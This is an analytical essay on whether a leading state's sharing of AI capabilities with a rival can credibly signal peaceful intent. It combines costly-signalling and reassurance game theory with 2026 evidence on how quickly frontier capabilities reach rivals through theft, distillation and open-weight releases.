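# Can Sharing AI Capabilities That Will Soon Leak Anyway Reassure a Rival?

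## Why would handing over a capability reassure a rival?

Capability sharing is the deliberate transfer of an AI capability from one power to another. It ranges from letting a foreign government query a model to giving it the model itself, along with the methods and machines behind it. Several writers on AI and international security have suggested that the state leading in AI could share capabilities with its main rival to lower the risk of conflict. Sharing would make the two more equal in power, and it might also show that the leader does not seek domination, since a state that did would want to keep its lead.

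Whether sharing shows good intentions depends on what the rival would have had without it. Suppose one state has trained a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any other, and it offers its rival a copy. The rival's intelligence service already expects to have an equal model in four months, through espionage or imitation. The offer helps the rival, which can start repairing its own software four months sooner. But it looks like weak evidence of good intentions, because a state with bad intentions would lose only four months of advantage by making the same offer. The *time to arrival*, T, is the number of months until the rival would have the capability anyway, which is four in this case.

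### The security dilemma and two kinds of sharer

The idea that a state might need to prove it is harmless comes from the study of the *security dilemma*. A state that builds up its power to protect itself also becomes better able to attack. Other states cannot see its aims, so they may arm in response or strike first. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) describes the outcome as conflict between states whose goals are compatible.

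The same AI model can serve both defence and attack. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Mythos to a restricted set of users, citing its skill at exploiting software flaws. The same skill lets Mythos find and patch those flaws, as the law and policy journal Just Security points out. Chinese officials have mostly seen Mythos as a threat. In August 2026 The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, described their fear that it could become an offensive cyber weapon and their resentment that Anthropic denies China even ordinary use. They were also drafting sanctions in case Washington moved first. Anthropic had argued in *2028* (2026) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, which could use AI for repression and to alter the balance of power. Each side can sincerely call its position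 defensive, but neither can check whether the other is sincere.

The most serious fear is of a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get one's way in every domain indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that AI could provide one, but they argue that the prospect alone could tempt a rival into preventive war.

*Reassurance* means trying to convince a rival that one's aims do not threaten it. According to Yoder, a state has reason to try this only if three conditions hold. The rival must be unsure of the state's goals. Those goals must not be so hostile that the state would rather pursue them at once than wait. And the rival must be able to protect itself in ways that hurt the state, for instance by arming or attacking. If the rival could do nothing, its distrust would not harm the state, and the state would have no reason to dispel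 it.

The rival in the invented case has to judge which of two kinds of sharer it faces. A *security-seeker* wants safety and gains little from dominating the rival, while a *hegemony-seeker* would use a lead to dominate it. Game theorists, including Andrew Kydd in his models of trust, distinguish the two by their preferences. A security-seeker prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a rival that cooperates, whereas a hegemony-seeker prefers to exploit it. The rival's *prior trust* is the probability it assigns, before the sharer acts, to the sharer being a security-seeker. The sharer hopes to raise that probability but does not need to raise it to certainty. Patell and Guest note that a rival may hold back from preventive war if it merely becomes more confident that it will survive.

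### What makes a signal believable

A hegemony-seeker would make the same peaceful statements as a security-seeker, so statements alone should not reassure the rival much. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence analysed the same problem in the job market, where employers cannot see how productive an applicant will be and every applicant claims to be good. In his example, a less productive worker is worth 1 to an employer and a more productive worker 2. Schooling adds nothing to either one's output, but the less productive worker finds it harder, so an amount of schooling *y* costs that worker *y* and the more productive worker only *y*/2.

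Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement then raises a worker's pay by 1. The more productive worker will get the schooling as long as *y\**/2 is less than 1, and the less productive worker will go without as long as *y\** is more than 1. If the requirement is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers meet it, so employers can tell the two groups apart, which economists call *separating*. If it drops below 1, both groups meet it and a diploma no longer shows who is productive, which is called *pooling*.

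The political scientist James Fearon adapted the idea to relations between states, and in 1997 he divided costly signals into two kinds. The sender incurs a *sunk cost* at the outset, whatever happens later. Mobilising troops is the usual example, though it is not a pure one because it also improves the sender's odds in a war. With *tied hands*, the sender suffers only if it breaks its word, as when voters or allies would punish a leader for retreating from a public commitment. Fearon was thinking of threats, where breaking one's word means backing down. In reassurance, the leader promises not to attack and would be punished for attacking.

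*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) showed that this pair is incomplete. It classified costs by when the sender incurs them and whether its later conduct changes them, giving four types. *Instalment costs* are those the sender incurs in the future whatever it does. When a state builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. *Reducible costs* come at the start, but the sender can recover them by keeping its word. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied all four types to AI.

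| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Examples for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At the outset | No | Licensing rules for algorithms; large investments in testing facilities |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | Public policy statements; votes in international bodies |
| Instalment | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems; accounting for chips in data centres |
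| Reducible | At the outset | Yes, the sender can recover it | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

None of these examples involves giving a capability to a competitor. Sharing a model once is a sunk cost, because the sharer cannot take it back. Sharing each new model as it appears is closer to an instalment cost. Quek notes that a sender may stop incurring some costs of this kind, and the same weakness applies here. The sharer would then need something further, such as tied hands, to make later sharing believable.

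Patell and Guest doubt that sunk or instalment costs can reassure a rival that fears a decisive advantage. Whatever its aims, a state on its way to such an advantage wants to avoid a preventive attack. An aggressive state wants this even more than a restrained one does, because it expects to dominate everyone once the danger has passed, so it would take on any such cost that a restrained state would.

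This is persuasive where the cost is money, but it applies less neatly to a transfer that shrinks the lead itself. A hegemony-seeker needs the lead for its plans and a security-seeker does not, so the same transfer can hurt the hegemony-seeker much more, just as schooling is harder for some of Spence's workers than for others. That difference is the basic reason to think that handing over a capability could reassure a rival. But a hegemony-seeker also has more to gain from being trusted, so the gift separates the two kinds only if the hegemony-seeker loses more by giving than it gains in trust. Patell and Guest do not examine this case. They mention deliberately preserving a balance of AI capabilities as an alternative to the strategy they study.

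The whole dispute turns on whose costs count. A credible signal, Yoder writes, must be costly "to a hypothetical dishonest sender", and it need not cost an honest one anything. Tied hands show why. A leader who means to keep a promise loses nothing by staking a reputation on it, yet the promise can still be convincing if a liar would pay dearly. Sharing could work in the same way. A security-seeker might part with a capability at no real sacrifice and still prove its intentions, provided that a hegemony-seeker would have found the sacrifice too great. An expensive gift, on the other hand, proves nothing if a hegemony-seeker would gladly bear the expense. To call a gift "too cheap" in this argument is to say that it is too cheap for a hegemony-seeker. (Most reassuring acts do cost honest states something as well, Yoder finds, which makes them rarer.)

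### What a state can share

How much a hegemony-seeker would lose depends on what it shares. The most limited form of sharing is access through an interface, where the model runs on the sharer's computers and the rival sends requests and receives answers. The sharer can read the requests, block some of them, slow the service or end it. A hegemony-seeker could therefore offer access and withdraw it when it mattered.

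Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a form of sharing that is harder to withdraw. The paper studies proposed AI chips with a built-in security processor that could prove to outsiders what a chip is doing, or restrict it. A leading state could place its model on the rival's own hardware if that hardware used such chips. The rival could use the model in private, and the leader could not take it back, but the rival could not copy it off the chips or remove its safeguards. The scheme depends on hardware that both states trust, which engineers would first have to develop.

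The sharer can also hand over the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without permission and alter it, including by removing its safeguards. To learn how to build the next model, the rival would need the training methods, the data and help from people who know how to use them. It would also need computing power, since a state with few suitable chips can run only a few copies of even the best model. A transfer could include any or all of these.

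### Proposals and current practice

Some proposals for sharing can work even if the rival learns nothing about the sharer's motives. Aarne and Petrie want to prevent one state from getting so far ahead that others feel driven to desperate measures. One of their "balance of power guarantees" is a rule, or a firm expectation, that states share access to leading models, possibly at a market price. Selling access would even out power as well as giving it away would, but it would reveal less about the seller's motives, because the payment would compensate a state seeking hegemony for part of what it gave up. Aarne and Petrie concede that such guarantees are "a big ask". Leading states would much rather promise that their AI will not threaten anyone's sovereignty, if they could make that promise credible, and keep the rest of their advantage.

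China Books Review's *Before parity*, written in April 2026, shortly before a planned summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, proposed something much narrower. The United States would offer to have Mythos test selected Chinese firms' software for vulnerabilities, and China would show restraint in return. Anthropic's own engineers would run the tests, under a cap on how much text the model could process. At the other extreme, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposed that the two countries build their best models together.

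Giving technology to an adversary has a nuclear precedent. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared permissive action links with the Soviet Union to reduce the risk of an accidental or rogue launch. These locks prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, so they make a rival's weapons safer without making them more powerful. The precedent therefore supports sharing safety technology more than sharing a model that can break into computer networks.

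With AI, it is also less clear who would do the sharing, because private companies own the leading American models. CSET warns that the companies' interests may differ from their government's. Patell and Guest reply that the government may buy or take closer control of the most important capabilities, and that foreign governments may assume close ties between companies and the state even where few exist. A rival that assumes this will interpret a company's refusal to share as national policy.

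In 2026, companies and governments have mostly resisted sharing AI capabilities. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic immediately refused a Chinese think tank representative's request for access to Mythos. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, and the company withdrew both, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026). The following month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss export limits and tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology.

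### The objection

Restrictions of this sort may not hold for long. *Leakage* means that a rival gains a capability without the sharer's consent. The rival can steal the weights, copy work that others have published, or use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Just Security reports that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly by distillation, and that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. A rival may also catch up through its own research or through an *open-weight release* of a comparable model, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. China Books Review reports that Anthropic's founder expects Chinese and open-source developers to replicate Mythos within six to twelve months.

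This leads to the objection to capability sharing as a signal. If the rival will have the capability within months anyway, the sharer gives up only those months of advantage. A hegemony-seeker would accept that loss to gain the rival's trust, so it would share the same capability as a security-seeker. The rival therefore cannot tell from the gift which of the two it is dealing with.

There are three replies. First, a lead of a few months can be worth a great deal. Second, a full, deliberate transfer gives the rival things that a leak does not. Third, the sharer may give up bargaining power that it could have used while the rival was still waiting.

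## How fast do AI capabilities reach rivals without permission?

The objection assumes that a rival will soon have a leading capability whatever the sharer does. The rival could rely on theft, distillation, open releases or its own research, and what it ends up with depends on the route. If it steals the weights, it has the model itself, whereas distillation only gives it material to train its own model. The public evidence is also much better for some routes than for others.

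### Theft of weights

Helen Toner, who leads CSET and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that AI companies protect their model weights above all else. She estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, which makes them hard but not impossible to smuggle out. A thief would get all of the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research, or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A thief can also take an unreleased model, so theft could give a rival new capabilities almost as soon as the developer has them.

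Toner lists several thefts from the AI industry. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 Linwei Ding became the first person convicted of AI-related economic espionage, for taking confidential files from Google, many about its AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers. None of these cases involved the weights of a leading model. Someone may have stolen such weights without the public learning of it, since neither the thief nor the victim would want to disclose it, but the public record gives no basis for estimating how often or how quickly this happens.

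Know-how is easier to steal than model weights. Toner points out that a valuable training technique may take only a few sentences to explain, and researchers carry such knowledge with them when they change employers. The rival then has to apply that knowledge in its own research.

### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as Google does to make its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about developers who distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. Toner stresses that they cannot copy a whole model this way. The model's answers let them speed up or skip some stages of training, but they have to do the rest themselves.

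By April 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published reports of Chinese companies distilling their models. Toner calls Anthropic's the most detailed. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, through more than 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Those totals depend on Anthropic's judgement of what the users were trying to do, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused.

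The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September 2026 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from its signals intelligence (NSA), cybersecurity (CISA) and federal police (FBI) agencies. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of the companies' AI development and said it had significantly shortened their development times.

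The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June 2026, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July. If the claim is right, a Chinese company trained a competing model on a new American model's outputs and launched it little more than five weeks after the American model's release.

Other details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, many months after R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not within the period the agencies give. This mistake is a reason not to rely heavily on any single item in the advisory's lists, though it does not discredit the whole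 advisory.

China rejected the accusations the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called them unfounded and attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. This defends the practice more than it denies that Chinese companies have trained on American models' answers.

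How much distillation contributes is still in dispute. Toner doubted that it was the only reason, or even the main one, that Chinese developers can follow American ones so closely. She said Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative" and that policy should not assume their progress comes from theft alone. She testified almost five months before the advisory, and the agencies may have evidence that she did not have. But Kimi K3's results give her view some support. On a coding leaderboard run by the model-ranking company Arena, it placed above Fable 5, one of the models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. A model that only imitated Fable 5 would probably not beat it, so Moonshot seems to have contributed a good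 deal of its own.

### Open releases and the rival's own research

An open-weight release is the simplest way for a capability to spread, and the developer cannot undo it. Between the United States and China, such releases transfer less capability than one might expect, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. When Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December 2026, it was already about six months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Beijing learns little new from downloading a Chinese model. When the rival is China, Chinese releases matter more as public evidence of what Chinese companies can already do.

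Those companies can improve a model quickly without building a new one from scratch. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and on 14 August announced GLM-5.3, which is much better at hacking. Z.ai said that both used the same base model and that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from *post-training*, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October, is likewise a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

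This looks like independent research, and much of it may be. But developers can also use distilled answers in post-training, and the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. A single model can therefore draw on both independent research and distillation, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

### How far behind are the followers?

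Outsiders can measure only the combined result. Most studies compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese developers make the leading open-weight models.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. In May 2026 it put the average for the year so far at four months and 8 points, with a likely range of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is roughly the gap between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released the following April.

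To get the May figure, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been clearly better, then counted the days between the two dates. The test for "clearly better" favors open models. Epoch recalculated all the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When Epoch instead required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

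The choice of tests matters as much as the statistics. A separate analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. For each benchmark, it took a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how many months after the first closed model an open model passed each score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, 4.3 months later.

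The difference probably arises partly because developers of open models tune them more heavily to public tests, as Epoch AI also suspects. The testing itself may also contribute. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting services to keep private questions secret, and a poorly configured service can lower a model's score.

Evidence from practical work is mixed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where the closed models did best. By contrast, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue rise sharply. A rival government would care about what a model can do in practice,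 so the longer lags on private tests are probably the better guide.

#### Cyber capabilities

Two groups have measured the lag in hacking, the capability in the invented case of the four-month offer. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. AISI also ran the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025, so the lag had shortened.

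The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a compatible conclusion, that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Epoch put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By then GLM-5.3 had replaced GLM-5.2 as the strongest open model. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity-only version of Epoch's index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

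AISI and Epoch measured the lag differently, so Epoch's figure does not mean that the followers had fallen further behind since AISI's tests. AISI counted from the release of the closed model to the release of the open model that matched it. Epoch counted back from October, two months after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. By AISI's method, GLM-5.3 took a little over five months to overtake GPT-5.4.

#### The newest models

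The most recent figures, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), also depend on how the lag is counted. Raschka took each major open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

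Raschka also calculated the lag at release for earlier models: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek's R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted Kimi K3 with the usual estimate that China was six to twelve months behind, and with a US government assessment in April that DeepSeek's newest model trailed by about eight months. On Raschka's measure, though, a lead of about three months remained.

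| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same analysis | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4–7 months |
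| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

### From a measured lag to the time to arrival

These lags include everything that Chinese companies worked out for themselves, so they don't measure the rate of leakage. This makes no difference to the objection, because T covers arrival by any route, and a hegemony-seeker loses its advantage whether the rival invents the capability or steals it. It does matter to a state that hopes to lengthen T through better security, because security can slow only the part of the catching up that depends on leakage. That part is large if the US agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese development, and smaller if Toner is right. No published estimate separates leakage from independent development.

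The lags also measure how long ago closed models performed as well as open models do now, but a state deciding whether to share needs to know T, the time its rival will take to reach the sharer's present level. On 3 December the best closed model on Raschka's index, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Past lags can only guide a forecast of how long Chinese developers will need to make up those 31 points. AISI warned in July that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

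Developers came close to repeating it within months. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By the end of September, Anthropic researchers were writing that models comparable to Mythos had arrived. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks on its own, the ability for which Anthropic had restricted Mythos. Epoch AI then gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, as summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

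Yet the United States kept its lead in cyber capabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 160, slightly below Mythos at 165, and by October Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171. The leading score on Epoch's general index also kept rising, from about 159 in April to 169 in October and 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A rival that stays five months behind gets every capability within five months but never catches up. A country that shares a model therefore gives up its lead in that model's abilities for the months the rival would have waited, but it can be ahead again as soon as it finishes its next model.

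Most of these comparisons measure the gap from when a closed model becomes public, which can be well after its developer first had it. Anthropic reportedly had Mythos in internal use by February 2026, two months before announcing it. Epoch AI notes that companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so its estimates may understate the real gap. Outsiders cannot distil a model they cannot query, so they can match it only through theft or independent research. However, keeping one model secret protects less if another company sells something nearly as good. Anthropic restricted Mythos, but OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to paying customers from April. GPT-5.5 has a cyber score close to Mythos's, and Z.ai allegedly distilled GPT-5.5.

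Chinese companies have unreleased models too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, twelve days before it published the weights, and must have had the model for some time before that. Measuring the lag up to the publication of the weights therefore somewhat overstates how long China takes to gain a capability. If Beijing went ahead with the limits on foreign access that officials discussed in July, Chinese companies might publish less, and foreigners would find it harder to tell how far behind China was.

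T also depends on when the sharer makes its offer. Suppose we count China as having the capability that made Mythos dangerous once GLM-5.3 arrived, although GLM-5.3 scores slightly lower than Mythos. If the United States had given Mythos to China in February, while Anthropic was still using it only internally, China would have gained about six months. An offer at the April announcement would have gained China about four months, and an offer in mid-July only one month.

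## When does expected leakage make a gift uninformative?

Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, but that alone does not show that the giver would sacrifice too little for a gift to reveal anything. A hegemony-seeker would compare the value of those months with the value of being trusted. In Kydd's theory of reassurance, which deals with this comparison, a signal of peaceful intentions can fail because the sender sacrifices either too little or too much.

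### Kydd's reassurance game

Kydd set out the theory in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and developed it in a 2005 book. He found that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to cooperate. He used this to discuss how Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes gave the game simple payoffs and then tested it in the laboratory.

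Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and then choose once more. Each player knows whether it is a security-seeker or a hegemony-seeker, but can only estimate which the other is.

| What happens | Payoff to a security-seeker | Payoff to a hegemony-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
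| It cooperates and the other defects | −1 | −1 |

Being exploited hurts both types equally, but only the hegemony-seeker prefers exploiting a partner to cooperating, so it always defects in a single round. A security-seeker cooperates only if it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a security-seeker too.

With two rounds, the players can use the first to learn about each other. Kydd multiplies the first-round payoffs by a weight, α, which sets how much the first round matters relative to the second. Suppose each player has a prior trust of 0.40, too low for cooperation in a single round, and would take cooperation in the first round as proof of good intentions.

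A hegemony-seeker that defects in the first round has a 40% chance of exploiting a security-seeker, which gives it 0.8α on average. It gets nothing in the second round, because the other player is now on its guard. If it cooperates first, it loses 0.2α on average but can then exploit a trusting partner in the second round, which is worth 0.8. It therefore does better by imitating a security-seeker when α is below 0.8. A security-seeker expects 0.2α + 0.8 from cooperating and 0.4α from defecting, so it cooperates when α is below 4. When α is between 0.8 and 4, only security-seekers cooperate in the first round, so they can recognise each other by their cooperation.

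The same calculation gives different limits for other levels of prior trust.

| Prior trust | Values of α at which only security-seekers cooperate first |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 to 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

Kydd used this result against the offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. In their view, a cooperative act is either so risky that even a peaceful state avoids it or so safe that a hostile state performs it too. Kydd answered that security-seekers can always find stakes between these extremes, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". He is right for these payoffs, but the range becomes very narrow when trust is low. At a prior trust of 0.10, the first round must matter between a fifth and a quarter as much as the second. Two states that can set the stakes freely might manage that. A state sharing an AI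 capability has much less control over the stakes, because how much it gives up depends partly on how soon the capability would leak.

The first-round stakes are the advantage the sharer gives up, and the second-round stakes are what it could later do to a rival that had lowered its guard. The first-round stakes are large if the capability would have stayed exclusive for two years, but small if the rival will have it within weeks. If the rival will have the capability soon, the stakes can fall below the lower limit, where hegemony-seekers share too.

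But expected leakage can also make sharing informative. Some capabilities are so valuable that even a security-seeker would otherwise refuse to share them. The sooner the rival would get such a capability anyway, the less the sharer loses by giving it away, so a security-seeker may become willing to share while a hegemony-seeker still refuses. The objection to sharing is based only on the harmful effect of leakage.

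In Kydd's game, the players act at the same time and can exploit each other, whereas here one state gives and the other judges. A one-sided version is closer to this problem and easier to calculate.

### A worked example

Suppose a month of exclusive possession is worth 1 to a security-seeker and 4 to a hegemony-seeker, which has more uses for a lead. Being believed is worth 12 to the security-seeker and 20 to the hegemony-seeker, which could do more with a rival's trust. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning.

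By sharing, each type loses the monthly value multiplied by T, the time to arrival. It shares if this loss is smaller than the value of being believed. The security-seeker therefore shares if T is below 12 months, and the hegemony-seeker shares if 4 × T is below 20, or T is below 5 months.

| Time to arrival | Cost to a security-seeker (reward 12) | Cost to a hegemony-seeker (reward 20) | Who would share? |
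|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 | 16 | Both |
| 7 months | 7 | 28 | Only the security-seeker |
| 14 months | 14 | 56 | Neither |

The gift separates the two types only when the capability is expected to leak in 5 to 12 months. At 7 months, a refusal is as revealing as a gift, because a security-seeker would have shared. At 14 months, both types refuse, so a rival would be wrong to treat a state as hostile merely because it kept a capability that nobody else was close to matching.

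The objection is correct about the four-month gift. Here a hegemony-seeker gives up 16 to gain 20, so it has a reason to share whenever it expects the rival to believe it. The 5-month limit shouldn't be compared with the lags of roughly four to seven months that testers have measured in hacking ability, though, because the limit comes from invented values and would change with different ones.

### What the rival learns

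Let *p* be the rival's trust before the gift and *m* the probability that a hegemony-seeker imitates a security-seeker by sharing. If security-seekers always share, then by Bayes' rule the rival's trust after receiving the gift should be *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *m*).

Suppose there are 100 possible sharers and the rival's prior trust is 0.40, so that 40 of them are security-seekers and 60 are hegemony-seekers. If all the hegemony-seekers imitate the security-seekers, the rival receives gifts from all 100, and its trust stays at 0.40 because only 40 of the givers are security-seekers. If half of the hegemony-seekers imitate, 40 of the 70 givers are security-seekers, and trust rises to 0.57. If none imitate, every giver is a security-seeker, and trust rises to 1.

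A hegemony-seeker may well imitate only some of the time. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, explains why with an example about threats. A challenger, which may be tough or weak, can escalate a dispute and will gain 10 if the defender gives way. A tough challenger gives up 5 to escalate. If a weak one must give up 11, it would be worse off even if it were certain to win, so it never escalates. The defender can then treat escalation as proof of toughness.

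If escalating lowers the weak challenger's payoff by only 7, bluffing can be worthwhile. The defender will give way only if it is at least 80% sure that the challenger is tough. If every weak challenger bluffed, the defender would resist and the bluffs would fail. If none did, the defender would always give way, and every weak challenger would want to bluff. So weak challengers bluff just often enough to leave the defender 80% sure. With a prior belief of 0.40 that the challenger is tough, one weak challenger in six bluffs.

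In Slantchev's example, a challenger signals by escalating. When escalation reduces a weak challenger's payoff by less, the defender resists more often, and bluffs do not become more common. The defender resists 15% of the time when the reduction is 7, and half the time when there is none.

The four-month gift works in much the same way if the rival is equally cautious. Suppose the rival will lower its guard only if it thinks the sharer is at least as likely to be a security-seeker as a hegemony-seeker. If every hegemony-seeker shared, trust would stay at 0.40, the rival would keep up its guard, and the hegemony-seekers would have given something away and gained nothing. In the stable outcome, two-thirds of the hegemony-seekers share. Then 40 of the 80 givers are security-seekers, so the rival's trust rises to exactly 0.50.

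At that level of trust, the rival is indifferent between lowering its guard and keeping it up. It lowers its guard just often enough that a hegemony-seeker breaks even by sharing. When T is 4, the hegemony-seeker gives up 16 for a chance of gaining 20, so the rival must lower its guard 80% of the time. This falls to 40% when T is 2 and 20% when T is 1. A security-seeker still finds sharing worthwhile because it gives up only a quarter as much, but the faster the leakage, the less often its gift leads the rival to lower its guard.

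A gift that involves little sacrifice can therefore have a small effect on a rival that starts out distrustful. If prior trust had been 0.60 instead, the rival would have been willing to lower its guard without any gift. Both types might then share to avoid suspicion, and the rival would learn nothing from the gift. Yoder and Haynes describe the same two outcomes in Kydd's game when the first-round stakes are too low. Hegemony-seekers always cooperate at first if trust is high, but only sometimes if it is low.

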